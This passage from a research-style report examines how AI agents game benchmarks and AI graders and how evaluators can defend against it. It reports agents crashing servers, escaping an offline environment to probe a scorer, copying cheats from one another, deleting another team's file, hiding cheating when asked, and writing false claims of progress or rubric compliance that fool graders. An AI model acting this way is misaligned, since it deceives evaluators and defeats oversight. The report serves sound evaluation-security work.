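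Hamin and Edelman use "solution contamination" for cases where an agent finds the answer, and "grader gaming" for cases where it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. Crashing the servers was grader gaming, but the agents didn't have to touch the scoring program. The program presumably checked for a sign of a successful attack that a crash also produces, so moving it to another machine wouldn't have prevented this.

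The percentages are lower bounds, since a search can miss cases. They look small partly because they are shares of all logs, not just the successful ones. If an agent seemed to solve 20% of a benchmark's tasks, and 4.8% of its runs succeeded by cheating, almost a quarter of its apparent successes would be false. The logs also come from past evaluations, so they are weak evidence about newer agents.

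CAISI advises evaluators to review transcripts for cheating, using AI tools to help human reviewers cover more of them. It also advises them to close loopholes, state the rules clearly in each task, and agree for each benchmark on what agents may use. Without such an agreement, one evaluator may allow web searches that another blocks, and their scores would measure different things. Loopholes are also unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions, because those models do the harder task and may score lower.

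### Repairs for the scoring program

In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley showed that eight agent benchmarks could give high scores to agents that hadn't solved the tasks. A month later, Wang, Li and colleagues sorted the flaws behind past incidents into eight recurring patterns and turned them into a checklist for benchmark designers (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026). They argue that benchmarks must be secure by design because frontier models hack rewards spontaneously. Their tool, BenchJack, uses coding agents to audit a benchmark for possible reward hacks. Designers could run such an audit before release and after every change to the tasks, although finding nothing doesn't prove that the benchmark is sound.

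Most repairs follow from asking what the agent can reach while it works.

| Weakness | Repair | What the repair leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can find the solution online or in later versions of the code | Allow only the sites that the task needs, and remove later versions | Solutions that the model memorized in training |
| The agent can change the tests or the scoring code | Score on another machine, with the original tests, after the agent has stopped | Faults in the original tests |
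| The agent can see every test | Add tests that it can't see | Faults that no test covers |
| The success condition is broader than the task | Check for the intended effect, not for a symptom that it shares with other events | Unforeseen ways to produce the effect |
| Agents can read each other's work | Give every run its own workspace, without shared messages | Habits that the agents bring from training |

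These repairs can change scores considerably. NIST cites an experiment by the company Scale AI, which had caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Some of that drop might come from losing useful material other than answers, so it suggests a problem but doesn't measure its size precisely.

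Clear rules in the task are also worth having, although they don't prevent cheating. They mainly rule out misunderstanding as an excuse, and they make it easier for a reviewer to say what counts as cheating.

### Agents that studied the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, investigated the incident and concluded in August that the agents mainly sought to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Faisal goes slightly further, writing that the agents were looking for ways to deceive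 the scorer.

Evaluators usually hide the answers, and this incident suggests that they should hide information about the scoring too. But an agent that can break out of its environment may find that information anyway. Ideally, a scorer should stay accurate even when the agent knows exactly how it works. A state check that tests for the intended result can come close to this, but an AI grader with known weaknesses can't.

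Cheating can also spread between agents, which is another reason to worry about the bulletin board. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

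Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop agents from copying it. In experiments that changed only the label on the cheat, most agents copied one labeled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. The habit also carried over to new tasks. On a new problem with no shared record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

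Catching a cheat is therefore not enough if other agents can still read it. An evaluator who tests single agents can keep their runs separate. If the agents have to work together, the evaluator should remove the cheat from the shared record, along with any review that describes it. Vaid's results don't show that this would stop the spread completely, since some agents cheated without an example.

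### How often current agents cheat

The broadest recent comparison is a reward-hacking test of 20 models on ordinary tasks, part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates taken directly from the tracker with tracker rates that Faisal reports.

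| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary widely among models from the same developer. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is at 62.8% and its Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. Neither the developer's name nor an earlier version's rate reliably predicts how often a model will cheat. These results also differ from an earlier experiment that NIST describes, in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. Developers may have reduced cheating since then, but the two tests are too different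 to establish a trend.

The low rates are based on few observations. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs per model, and a single cheating run would give a rate of 0.8%. The real number of runs is probably higher, since several of the published rates aren't possible with 125 runs, but even 500 runs would contain only four cheats at that rate. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the best models is therefore uncertain, but the gap between 4% and 60% clearly isn't due to chance.

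The test also counts failures other than attacks on a grader. These include agents that crossed a boundary they should have respected, such as one that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. That is a serious failure, but not an attempt to raise a score. The headline rate therefore doesn't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 3.8 Flash would tamper with a scoring program.

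Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether each scenario is fair. In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2026) states that it pays for its public evaluations itself and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI labs, so it isn't fully independent financially.

The hack rates should be cited with a date because the published figures differ. The announcement gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for the five models with "the lowest hack rates", all from OpenAI and Anthropic. This doesn't quite match the table, where the lowest rate is 0.8% and a Google model falls within that range at 8.0%. Faisal also describes the rates as shares of scenarios, which can't be right, since 62.8% of 25 scenarios would be 15.7 scenarios.

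The UK government's AI Security Institute used a narrower definition in a July 2026 study of cheating in its own cybersecurity evaluations, which ask a model to find a hidden string of characters within a defined scope. A run counts as cheating if the model leaves that scope or takes an action that the rules explicitly prohibit. All five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat without being prompted to. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

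AISI adds that, to the best of its knowledge, none of its reported results includes an undetected cheat. An evaluator can't honestly promise more, because an undetected cheat looks like a legitimate success.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is also unreliable. CyberScoop quotes AISI's finding that models "did not reliably report this behavior when asked" and often did not mention it in their reasoning. Yet models can apparently identify cheating as unwanted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes systems that disavowed cheating strategies when asked, although they used such strategies in METR's tests. A model's stated view of cheating is therefore weak evidence of whether it cheats.

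Rates from different tests are hard to compare because each test counts different behaviors. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks where they could skip verification steps, infer answers from nearby metadata or tamper with functions used in the evaluation. Skipping a check and rewriting the scoring function would both raise a combined rate, but they call for different responses. Evaluators should publish separate counts for finding the answer, changing the scoring, exploiting a loose success condition and breaking other rules.

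### False reasoning in the record

An agent can also mislead an AI grader through what it writes, without tampering with the scoring. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how much the agent's reasoning alone can change a verdict. A language model rewrote the reasoning in 800 runs by web agents, while the actions and screenshots stayed the same, so any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the rewritten text. Nine models served as graders.

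In one run, which closely resembles the hotel example, an agent had to book a stay from 30 March but clicked 31 March. The grader identified the wrong date and failed the run when it was shown the original reasoning. It passed the run when the reasoning was changed to claim falsely that the date was right, even though the record still included the click on 31 March.

Rewriting only the style of an agent's reasoning, for instance to make the agent sound more competent, raised graders' false positive rates by about 5 to 10 percentage points. False claims of progress raised them by 20 to 30 points for some graders. The published figures for GPT-4o imply that it passed about 29% of failed runs with the original reasoning and about 56% when the reasoning falsely claimed progress.

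If the rewriting doesn't affect verdicts on good runs, its effect on an agent's score is:

rise in reported success rate = share of failed runs × rise in false-positive rate

If false reasoning raises the rate at which a grader passes failed tasks by 27 percentage points, an agent that fails 60% of its tasks would gain about 16 points, and one that fails 20% would gain about five. False reasoning therefore helps weak agents most and can reverse a ranking. Correcting the scores with human labels won't fix this if the labeled runs came from agents that reported honestly.

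The graders' ordinary accuracy did not predict their resistance to manipulation. Most scored similarly on the original runs, but their false positives rose by very different amounts. An evaluator who picks the grader that agrees best with human labels might pick one that is easy to mislead, so resistance needs a separate test.

Poor reading of images explains only part of the effect. When GPT-4o received written descriptions of the screenshots instead of the images, false claims of progress still raised its false positives by 17.5 points. The study's examples suggest that graders accepted the agent's explanation without comparing it with the agent's actions, or treated effort as completion. Some also excused an unfinished task because of invented technical problems.

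These results have limits. The researchers wrote the false reasoning on purpose, so the study measures what a grader would accept, not how often agents produce such text. It also does not test whether agents learn to produce it when an AI grader's scores reward them. GPT-5 supplied some of the reference verdicts, though the researchers validated these against human judgments. All the tasks were on the web, where the agents couldn't alter the environment to support their claims.

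### Warnings and stricter graders

An easy defense is to tell the grader not to trust the agent's reasoning. The study tested such a warning against false claims of progress.

| Grader | Rise in false positives without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 36 points | 32 points |
| GPT-4o | 27 points | 18 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| o4-mini | 7.5 points | 3 points |

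The warning helped every grader in the table, but it helped the most easily manipulated one least. Having the grader first list the key points of the task also helped, but less consistently.

Repeated grading did little to counter false claims. Taking the majority of 32 GPT-4o verdicts instead of four reduced the relative rise in false positives only from about 93% to 84%. A false statement in the record skews most verdicts in the same direction. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer helped more, but cost more and didn't remove the problem.

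The graders that best resisted manipulation recognized the fewest real successes. Strong warnings or removing the reasoning lowered sensitivity by 10 to 20 points. According to the study, these measures mostly make the grader stricter without improving its ability to tell real progress from false.

Looking at only one error rate hides whether a warning about false reasoning makes a grader more accurate or only stricter. Suppose a grader passes 80 of 100 good runs and 50 of 100 failed runs with false reasoning. If a warning changes these numbers to 65 and 35, the grader has become stricter, but the gap is still 30. If they change to 78 and 35, the gap grows to 43, and the warning has helped the grader tell good runs from failed ones. An evaluator who counts only false positives would rate the two warnings as equally good, even though the first would unfairly lower the scores of honest agents.

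The nine graders date from 2024 and 2025, and a comparable test of 2026 models as graders is still missing. The closest recent evidence is about agents. Gray Swan's tracker also measures how models respond to malicious instructions hidden in the content they read, a situation similar to a grader reading a submission that contains instructions addressed to it. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A low rate on this test isn't enough to show that a model is a reliable grader, because resisting an instruction is different from doubting a false statement of fact.

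### Defenses in order

The defenses below begin with those that remove an opportunity, because a grader can't misjudge an attack that never happens.

Evaluators should isolate scoring from the agent being graded. The agent should stop before scoring starts, and the scoring program should run elsewhere from a clean copy. It should treat the agent's files as data and never run them with access to the scores. The evaluator should keep hidden tests, answers and the grader's instructions out of the agent's reach. Agents should be unable to reach each other unless the task requires it. After the Hugging Face incident, an evaluator shouldn't assume that an environment is closed just because its designers intended it to be. Attempts to connect outside the environment should trigger an alarm.

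Removing the agent's reasoning takes away most of what can mislead the grader, but it can also make the grader miss real successes. In *Gaming the Judge*, o4-mini recognized up to 13 percentage points fewer of them without the reasoning. The loss was smaller in the phone tests on MobileJudgeBench. A compromise would be to grade in two passes. The grader first decides each criterion from the agent's actions and what the environment returned. It then reads the reasoning only for criteria that remain unclear, as a hint about where in the record to look. Nobody seems to have tested this order against false reasoning, so it needs a trial before anyone relies on it.

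The grader should not credit a claim of progress or accept an excuse unless an observation supports it. If the agent reports that a website was broken, the record should contain the error page. Even then, the run fails on outcome. A program that checks the grader's quotations should also check who wrote the quoted text. When an agent writes a note to a file and later opens the file, the note appears as tool output, but it is still the agent's own claim.

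AI graders seem to be good at spotting obvious cheating when they review transcripts afterwards. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on and compared three ways of detecting it against human review: hidden tests, AI graders and a check for edited test files. The AI grader was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little. Reviewers should concentrate on actions, since AISI's models often didn't mention cheating in their reasoning.

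A flag from such a review isn't proof, especially when cheating is rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 runs contain cheating, and that the reviewing model catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs:

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With cheating | 100 | 90 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 495 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15%, would be correct. A person should confirm a flag before it changes a score. Reviewers can save work by starting with the runs that passed, because a failed attempt to cheat doesn't inflate the success rate. To study how often agents try to cheat, they also need to read failed runs.

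Human and AI reviewers can both be unreliable, so it helps to test an AI grader on cases where the correct answer is certain. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable hacks into Terminal-Bench tasks, so that a program can identify an agent that uses one. Impossible tasks are also useful, because any pass on a task with no honest solution is a cheat or a grading error. Runs from either kind of task can show how much cheating an AI grader would miss.

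To test whether misleading text fools the grader, an evaluator can give it failed runs whose reports falsely claim success, along with honest reports of the same runs and some successful runs. The evaluator should test each kind of false report separately and repeat the test whenever the grader or the agents change. The test can't cover kinds of manipulation that nobody has thought of, so the evaluator should keep reviewing transcripts even after the grader passes, though at a lower rate.

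### How to count a run with cheating

After reviewers confirm a cheat, the evaluator must decide what to do with the run. METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how much this decision can affect a model's measured performance. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The table shows METR's three values for Sol from June 2026 beside those for a hypothetical agent with 50 honest successes, 30 failures and 20 successes by cheating.

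| Treatment of runs with cheating | Hypothetical agent's success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 62.5% | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | Over 270 hours |

The longest time horizon is at least 23 times the shortest, even though both come from the same runs of the same model. METR doesn't consider the figures robust. A time horizon is probably more sensitive than an ordinary success rate because success declines gradually as tasks get longer, so a modest change in the results on long tasks can greatly change the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

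For someone who wants to use the agent, a cheat is a failure because the work isn't done. Estimating the model's capability is harder, because it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if the shortcut hadn't existed. Counting cheats as failures therefore probably underestimates its capability, and counting them as successes probably overestimates it. Excluding those tasks assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the rest. If agents cheat mainly when a task is too hard for them, the resulting estimate will be too high.

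Fixing the loophole and rerunning the affected tasks is better than using any of the three rates, provided that every agent in the comparison gets the repaired tasks. If that is too expensive, the evaluator should headline the rate that counts cheats as failures, and publish the other two rates and the number of confirmed cheats with it. A safety evaluator who wants to avoid underestimating a dangerous capability also has reason to look at the highest rate.

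## When the grade is used as a training reward

A grading error in a benchmark distorts a result, but when the grade is a training reward, the model learns to produce more of whatever the grader wrongly credited. As described earlier, phone agents trained with more accurate graders did better. But most of the detailed evidence comes from models that write answers to medical and scientific questions, which are easier to study than whole agent runs.

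### From a rubric score to a changed model

Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely. With an AI grader and a rubric, one training step works like this:

1. The software picks a task and its rubric, in which every criterion has a weight.
2. The model writes several answers to the task, for example 16, without seeing the rubric.
3. The AI grader marks each criterion as met or not met in each answer.
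4. The software computes each answer's reward, which is the weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight.
5. The software compares the rewards of the answers to the same task.
6. It adjusts the model's internal parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Training repeats this for hundreds of steps. A common method for the comparison, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

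advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes four answers that all deserve 0.60, but the grader gives one of them 0.65 because it includes an assurance that nothing is missing. The average is 0.6125 and the standard deviation is about 0.022, so this answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the other three get about −0.6. If the undeserved bonus had been 0.20 instead of 0.05, the advantages would be the same, because the formula for the advantage divides by the standard deviation. When answers are otherwise equally good, even a tiny grading error determines which one the training reinforces. Real differences in quality can outweigh the error early in training, but those differences probably shrink once the model has learned most of what it can.

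### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a grader's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is random error that slows learning, but its effects largely cancel out over thousands of answers because it doesn't consistently favor any behavior. Bias depends on features of the answer, such as self-praise, that a model can learn to produce. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in average bias while average true quality stays level or falls.

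In a hypothetical example, a grader adds 0.20 to any answer that claims to be complete, whether or not it is:

| Training step | True quality | Answers with the claim | Average bias | Training score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 5% | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 90% | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The training score rises by 0.29 points by step 200, and 0.20 of that is real improvement. The 0.10 points gained after that are all grader bias, but the training score doesn't show the change. A comparison with human labels at step 0 would have found an average error of 0.01, so a grader that passed its test before training can be badly wrong by the end.

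Nobody can observe true quality directly in real training, so Wang and colleagues added a known bias to the grades. One AI grader scored the answers normally, a second checked for a chosen feature, and an answer with that feature got 0.5 extra points. The features were certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each bonus on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions.

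Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the other two, blessings in instruction-following and the fixed format in health answers, the model never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced these features too rarely for training to reinforce them.

A model in training seems to discover a grader's bias more easily when the favored feature already occurs in good answers. On the instruction-following dataset, the rewarded words were slightly more common in successful answers early in training, and hacking began at step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and hacking didn't begin until step 478. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it suggests that the most dangerous biases are those that favor features resembling signs of quality.

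The table compares the trained models on tests of the skill they were trained for.

| Reward during training | Instruction-following test | Health test |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Normal grader | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a fixed format | 27.3 | No hacking |
| Bonus for blessings | No hacking | 43.2 |

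Four of the six hacking models scored lower than the model without any training. Yet on Arena-Hard, a general test in which an AI grader compares answers, the model trained on the instruction-following data to praise itself scored 10.5, while the one trained with the normal grader scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's grader shares some of the preferences the model had learned to exploit.

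A bonus of 0.5 is probably much larger than most natural biases, since the study counts an answer as successful once its normal score exceeds 0.5. The experiment shows how hacking develops, but not how common it is with an ordinary grader.

### A weak grader and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied graders with only their natural errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers at regular intervals, but the training did not use the panel's grades.

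The main measure is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader credits it now but did not at the previous check, 25 steps earlier.

| | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's agreement with the panel before training | 83% medical, 76% science | 92% in both |
| Rejected new credits, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
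| Rejected new credits, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |
| Medical model on HealthBench, a separate test | Peaked at 0.293, then fell | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

By the end of the medical training, about two-thirds of the model's gains between checks were false credit, even though an evaluator might accept 83% agreement from a cheap grader. The rise in false credit was nearly the same in larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

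The share of false credits can rise because the model exploits more of the grader's errors, or because it runs out of real improvements while the errors continue at the same rate. Either is a reason to stop training. The panel's scores leveled off while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing, so the later gains were mostly not real.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a grader wrongly gave credit into three kinds. In 36%, the criterion required several things and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific point. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria and naming the exact fact required should therefore help with either grader,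 although the study didn't test this.

### Correct grading of an incomplete rubric

Even a perfect grader can reward the wrong thing if the rubric does. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the strong grader against the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

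Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained model about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for the absence of errors or other faults. During training, the share of "presence" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for "absence" criteria fell slightly. The answers also grew longer and contained more false claims.

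The cause is uncertain because the experiments didn't include a model trained on rebalanced rubrics. The panel's verdict without a rubric might also exaggerate the harm if its members dislike long answers, although the extra false claims are a more serious complaint than length. The practical difficulty is that a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain but not every falsehood it should avoid.

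### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

Models can also learn to replace the required content with statements about it. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated finished answers written by a larger model that had seen the rubric. In on-policy distillation, the smaller model wrote its own answers, and the larger model, again with access to the rubric, guided it by supplying probabilities for each next word.

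After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, the researchers searched the answers for references to the rubric and for statements about an answer's own correctness, structure or length. They then had Qwen3-32B, the grader used in training, regrade the flagged answers and instructed it not to give credit for such statements alone.

| Preparation | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
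|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The flagged answers in the first row lost an average of 0.57 points. One of them was supposed to derive a formula in statistical physics. It stated that it had presented the derivation and met the requirements, and the grader gave it a perfect score. The other model wrote out actual equations for the same question and got 0.648.

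These answers resemble the overclaims of deployed agents, though the experiment doesn't prove that training causes those overclaims. It is the clearest example of a grader rewarding answers for looking finished, since the same grader stopped giving them credit once it was told what to ignore.

For their main comparison, Wang, Shi and colleagues used a stricter procedure. GPT-4o-mini had to quote the passage that met each content criterion, and the researchers checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. The larger fine-tuned model then scored 0.815 on science questions and its distilled counterpart scored 0.829. This gap is far smaller than the one in the table, so the size of the problem evidently depends on the model, the point in training or the grader.

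Requiring the grader to quote the response removes credit for content that isn't there, but it doesn't establish that the quoted content is true. A model could still earn a higher reward by adding plausible false statements, as Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest. When grading agents, the grader can reduce this risk by quoting what the environment returned, as recommended earlier.

The distilled model's low rate of empty claims is encouraging, but it is reported for only one dataset, and nobody knows whether it would stay low with longer training. The search for key phrases would also miss empty claims that a model had learned to word differently.

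### The held-out grader and its blind spot

The standard way to detect reward hacking is to have a second, stronger grader score the model's answers at intervals, without using those scores for training. If the training grader's scores keep rising while the second grader's fall, the model is probably exploiting the first grader.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they also scored the models with a second grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, too much to grade every training answer. On difficult health questions from outside the training set, both graders' scores rose at first. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%.

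The 72% is not proof of hacking by itself, because GPT-4o-mini may always have been more lenient. Constant leniency would raise its whole curve but couldn't make the two curves move in opposite directions. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the second grader's errors could change as the answers change. If Claude penalized length, for example, its score could fall because the answers grew longer, even if their content was no worse.

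The opposite mistake, missing real hacking, is more dangerous. Suppose that in the earlier hypothetical example a second grader also credits false claims of completeness, but adds only 0.10 instead of 0.20. Its average score would rise from 0.65 at step 200 to 0.70 at step 400, although quality had stopped improving. If it added the full 0.20, the two graders would agree perfectly, and comparing their scores would not reveal the hacking.

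Using a second grader from another developer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since different models often make the same errors. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with each other in comparable studies, but the researchers don't rule out errors that the panel shares with the training graders. A developer should also have people label answers from late in training, because by then the model may have learned to produce answers that both graders misjudge.

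Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that requires no second grader. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and then calculate how probable the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative and moves toward zero as the model learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write if it could see it. In all four main training runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. With the weak grader, the training score never indicated when to stop training. But the gap relies on the rubric being sound, so it probably can't reveal that a rubric rewards long and inaccurate answers.

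### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues also tested a remedy. At each training step, the software randomly leaves out some of the rubric's criteria and computes the reward from the rest. It uses the same criteria for all answers to a task, so the comparison between them stays fair. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then raises the reward less reliably, while an answer that is better in many respects still tends to score higher.

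The table shows Claude's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Test and training method | Best score | Average from step 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

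Late in training, the largest gain on ResearchQA was seven percentage points, with this model, and the largest on HealthBench-Hard was three points, with a model half its size. The smallest model gained nothing on HealthBench-Hard when half the criteria were dropped. The method needs no extra grading, and it hardly lowered the score on the full rubric during training.

But dropping criteria only slows the decline. On ResearchQA, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Stopping the ordinary training at its best point would have produced a model that scored 67.5%, about ten points more than the dropout model's late average. Stopping at the right time requires a trustworthy second grader, though, and dropout is most useful to developers who don't have one or who stop too late.

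Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also tested a version that drops similar criteria as a group, which raised Claude's scores further. Neither version is likely to stop a trick that works on every criterion at once. For example, a general claim to have met the rubric could earn credit on whichever criteria remained.

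### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before a model learns to exploit them. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Rubric Armor* (2026), one AI agent writes a bad answer that meets every criterion of a rubric, and another model confirms that the answer has a serious defect. A third agent then revises the rubric until the bad answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the revision hasn't damaged the other criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds but stops early if several pass without an accepted change.

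In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the capital's name, so the answer got full marks until the revised rubric checked the location too.

On nine sets of paired answers, the revised rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning with the revised rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. These results are encouraging, but scoring two existing answers is an easier test for a rubric than hundreds of training steps in which a model searches for its weaknesses. The method can repair only the faults that its attacker finds and its quality checker recognizes, so the revised rubrics may still reward other kinds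 of false statements.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics on 169 tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. Each task comes with a list of permitted and prohibited claims. A model that doesn't see this list writes a rubric, an attacking model writes an answer designed to score well on it, and a grader applies the rubric to that answer and to an honest one. The rubric fails if the attacker's answer makes a prohibited claim and still scores at least as high as the honest one.

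One task required an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no trials of prevention. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, treating the absence of trials as proof of no effect. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100 and the honest answer scored 36, so training on this rubric would teach a model to invent a number.

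Rubrics written by eleven models failed on 8 to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on the model. On 45 especially difficult tasks, even the best model's rubrics failed 36% of the time, while rubrics based on a list of permitted and prohibited claims never failed. Good rubrics for such tasks are possible, but whoever writes them must know beforehand what the evidence does and does not support.

The measured failure rate also depends heavily on the model that checks for prohibited claims. When Qin and colleagues kept the same set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores but changed this checker's configuration, the rate went from 33.3% to 75.6%. The test is better for finding bad rubrics than for estimating how common they are. A developer who uses it should also include some of the benchmark's 48 answerable tasks. Otherwise, a rubric that rewards every refusal would look excellent.

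### The same pressure without training

In the ivermectin attack, the attacker read the rubric and wrote to fit it, without changing any model's parameters. Automatic prompt optimization similarly pushes an agent's instructions toward what the grader rewards. A program proposes several versions of the instructions, runs the agent with each, and keeps the one that gets the highest grade. In September 2026, Wahi described eleven ways an AI grader's signal failed in such a process.

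Suppose one version produces work with a true quality of 0.60, which the grader scores accurately, and another produces work with a true quality of 0.57, which the grader overrates by 0.10. The program keeps the second version because it scores 0.67, although its work is worse.

Noise matters more when a program picks one winner than it does in training. If 20 versions are equally good and each measured success rate has a standard error of five percentage points, the version with the highest measured rate will appear about nine points better than it is. Testing the winner on new tasks with the same grader reveals this exaggeration but not the grader's bias, which will affect the new results too. Detecting the bias requires human labels, a state check or a grader that doesn't share it.

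A person can read optimized instructions, which is an advantage over changed parameters. An instruction to assure the reader that the agent was thorough is a warning sign, while an instruction to check the booking date is probably a real improvement. The developer can also delete a bad instruction much more easily than remove a habit the agent acquired in training.

### Keeping the chain of thought away from training graders

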